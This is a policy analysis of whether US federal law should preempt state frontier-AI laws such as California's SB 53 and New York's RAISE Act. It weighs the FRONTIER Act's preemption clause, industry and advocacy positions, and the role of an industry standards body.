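Federal law should probably override state AI laws only on subjects where Congress has already put equally strong duties into effect. A single national rule would spare developers some duplicated work and reduce the number of people who see sensitive reports. But three states have passed laws on frontier models and Congress has passed none, so overriding the state laws before federal duties take effect would leave little more than voluntary commitments.

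### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* traces the power to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law the "supreme Law of the Land". Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it overrides. Courts can also infer that a federal law overrides a state one, for instance because nobody could obey both.

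Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and a state law gave them three. If the federal rule were a floor, the state could keep its three-day deadline. If it were a ceiling, the 15-day deadline would apply everywhere. A moratorium would bar state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so developers would have no deadline.

### What the state laws require

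California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks they find in their internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

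New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent verification of key disclosures, according to Lehane.

SAFA's reported plan overlaps with most of these duties:

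| Duty | State law | What SAFA would add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California, New York | More specific practices for the framework to include |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | California, New York | Common test methods, which would make the reports easier to compare |
| Report serious incidents to the state | California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York within 72 hours | Its own reporting rules, which could duplicate the states' |
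| Protect employees who raise safety concerns | California | Nothing known |
| Have outsiders verify disclosures | Illinois | Qualifications for the auditors |

Duplication need not be expensive, because a company could write one framework that satisfied both the states and SAFA. State law would still matter, since California, unlike SAFA, can fine a company that ignores its own framework. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. Neither requires a developer to submit its model to an outside tester or lets the state stop a release.

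### Attempts to clear away state rules

The first serious attempt at preemption came in 2025, when the House added a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI models and systems to a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

The 99–1 vote overstates senators' opposition to preemption. The Center for American Progress attributes the failure partly to drafting flaws and to the difficulty of fitting the ban into the rules for budget bills. It also says the wording reached further than the sponsors publicly claimed. A compromise also collapsed that week when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

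Supporters tried again at the end of the year through the annual defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up and conceded that the bill wasn't the best place for the measure. Both attempts would have removed state rules without setting a meaningful federal standard, and both provoked an uproar.

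In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify the state AI laws it considered onerous. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes the order's aim as a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

The order left every state law in force. The privacy group EPIC has since contested each federal move on preemption, and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an order alone cannot override state law. An agency sometimes can, but only with power from Congress, which has not clearly given any agency that power over frontier models.

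In March 2026 the White House released a nonbinding framework that asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted in a critical Just Security article. The framework advised against creating a new AI regulator and favored existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*. Just Security counts nearly 100 state AI measures in 38 states. Most states have no frontier law, so a broad override would affect many laws on other subjects.

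The law firm Morgan Lewis expected Congress to avoid a single broad clause overriding state AI laws. Its *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) cites a draft by Blackburn as a sign that Congress might preempt state laws issue by issue and specify which ones would survive. The main House bill has since taken that approach.

### The FRONTIER Act's ceiling

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of models. The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) gave two California examples: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated media. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes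 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

LawAI called this the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption, and on 23 July they and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, the non-profit that promotes outside audits, praised the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

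Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't target developers. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is aimed at.

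The July clause, Section 9, covers less than the June draft but has no end date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have lasted three years. If the federal rules proved weak, states would have to persuade Congress to change them.

The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) would also leave gaps. A developer that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years must now publish a safety framework under California law. The federal requirement would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion over those three years, so this company would be exempt. The company would still have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but California could no longer require the framework.

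The bill's timing might also leave a gap of at least a year in which neither the states nor the federal government could enforce a safety framework. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, Section 9 would apply at once, but large developers would have until 1 February 2028 to publish a federal framework. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier. They would have a year to do so after the government licensed the first one, so this requirement might not take effect until the second half of 2028.

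Section 9's effect on state laws depends heavily on how courts read the word "new". The sponsors' summary suggests that the section would displace existing state laws. A court could instead decide that it blocks only duties that go beyond the federal ones, or only laws that states pass later. Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal rules by letting states enforce their laws until each federal duty takes effect.

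The bill leaves states some power. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, though they could not proceed if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. Those protections would matter because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises.

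A less visible clause would override state liability law. Licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury that their wilful misconduct caused. The immunity could attract firms to a small market, since few could survive such a lawsuit. But it would remove one reason for verifiers to be careful, leaving the government's power to revoke licences as the main check.

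### After the midterms

The July bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and is not known to have reached a vote. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. Neither the revised version, the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act had become law by early December.

These bills will lapse if they don't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A Democratic bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, so Jung's view that preemption requires a bipartisan compromise still holds.

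The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The dispute over state disclosure rules would hardly matter for the banned systems, since no developer could lawfully build them. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

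### Where the companies and advocacy groups stand

OpenAI treats state laws as a step toward a national standard. Under what Lehane calls "reverse federalism," states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard in practice, and Congress then adopts a federal one. He wants each state law to require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He would leave states free to experiment on youth protection, energy and AI education.

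This approach allows useful rules now instead of making everyone wait for Congress, but it discourages states from trying anything stricter on frontier safety. Lehane warns against "policy creep", yet he praises Illinois's independent verification, which added to what California and New York had done.

In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic opposes preemption unless federal law matches or exceeds the strongest measures the framework proposes. Even then, the company argues, Congress should displace state law only on the specific functions it has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. Courts should resolve any doubt in the states' favor, and developers that comply with federal law could still be sued under state law.

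The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to Anthropic's position on the scope of preemption. It would cover fewer models, because its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the one Anthropic proposes. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the agency Anthropic proposes could also act when a developer hadn't completed a proper evaluation. By Anthropic's test, the July bill was probably too weak to justify preemption.

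The other large developers have said less. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Google appears to defer to federal authority on national security but takes no explicit position on preemption, and they record no explicit position for Meta. Microsoft's Brad Smith has criticized the present rules, but that criticism is not a request to override state law.

The September letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, asks for binding federal minimum standards and for states to keep the right to add their own. It also warns Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The 20 organisations that signed it include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed.

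Some state Republicans take a similar view. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whose own AI safety bill failed, supports a federal standard but opposes a moratorium on state AI laws, telling Bloomberg Government that "silencing states is not the answer" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*).

### The case for one national rule

A single federal rule would make better use of scarce auditors. If three states each required an audit of the same six developers, using different methods, the few organisations that can test for deception or virology skills would have to do 18 audits instead of six. Most of the extra work would add little safety. A federal licence and a common audit report would let auditors use that time to test more models or run harder tests.

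A single federal rule would also protect secrets, because fewer government offices would hold them. An incident report might describe how someone stole a model's weights or defeated its safeguards. Exempting these reports from public records laws keeps journalists from obtaining them, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal them from any state office that has a copy.

There is also a democratic argument for federal override, since Ohioans use products shaped by California law but can't vote for California's legislators. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan add that only a law written by both parties will last. SAFA has less democratic legitimacy than either level of government, since nobody outside its member companies would elect its leaders.

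Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which wants states to keep their powers, accepts that preemption would in principle simplify compliance. But overriding the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois today would save developers little paperwork, because the three laws require much the same things, as Lehane himself stresses. The compliance argument for preemption therefore rests mainly on a fear that future state laws will conflict.

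Obernolte argued in 2025 that a moratorium on state AI regulation would help small companies succeed, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. AB 2013 supports his point because it has no size threshold and so covers startups and open-source developers. SB 53 does not support it, because very few small companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, the law's threshold.

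Congress could also get much of the benefit of overriding state laws without barring stricter ones. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reports. If other states did the same, a developer could file one report, and states could still act if the federal rule was weakened.

A federal ceiling on state rules is easiest to defend for the format of incident reports and the licensing of auditors, where differences between states waste effort. The case for one is weakest for safety rules themselves, because nobody yet knows which rules work. States had already legislated in the three areas that the FRONTIER Act would take over, so Congress has learned from their experiments, but a permanent ceiling would prevent new ones.

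### What an industry body would change

SAFA could strengthen the political case for preemption. Supporters of preemption could argue that once the leading developers follow a common standard, state rules only add costs. The White House's March framework already combined preemption with a common standard.

The argument is weak because preemption would then replace a duty California can enforce with one a company can abandon. Congress has not accepted such an exchange so far. Lawmakers twice dropped proposals for preemption that lacked a federal standard, although that was before SAFA existed.

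It is harder to establish whether an industry body would delay legislation. Earlier voluntary efforts didn't prevent state legislation. California passed SB 53 two years after the 2023 White House commitments and the founding of the Frontier Model Forum.

The federal evidence is mixed. The White House stayed with self-regulation after the September accord, which is consistent with delay, but it had opposed a new regulator since March. OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act on 15 September, the same day it confirmed its work on a standards body, so at least one SAFA founder was pursuing both legislation and a standards body.

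According to the Carnegie Endowment, recent attempts at a federal privacy law failed because of disagreement over whether to override state laws, while states kept passing their own. A frontier AI bill could fail for the same reason, even if every company supported its safety rules. Senators who want a law soon therefore have a practical reason to set a federal minimum that states can exceed, or to leave preemption for a later bill.

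The best-supported idea is that an industry body could supply standards for a law to adopt. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the most demanding had failed. For example, companies wrote frontier frameworks voluntarily before California required large developers to publish and follow them. But CSIS's finding also suggests that industry practice can limit what legislators will demand, as well as give them a starting point.

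SAFA's standards could enter the law through existing wording. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement for "widely-accepted" approaches and methods. Firms applying for a federal verifier's licence would also have to submit the benchmarks they planned to use, which could be SAFA's.

That would give SAFA more influence than its voluntary status suggests, because companies could change what the law expected of them by changing their own standard. The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, and verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. SAFA would struggle to qualify as a verifier because the developers are founding it.

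The government could set the standards itself, as the September letter demands, and still use SAFA's technical work. An agency could adopt a specific version of a SAFA test after public comment, change the parts it considered too lenient, and decide separately whether to accept later versions. If the federal rule set only a minimum, a state that still thought the test too weak could require a harder one.
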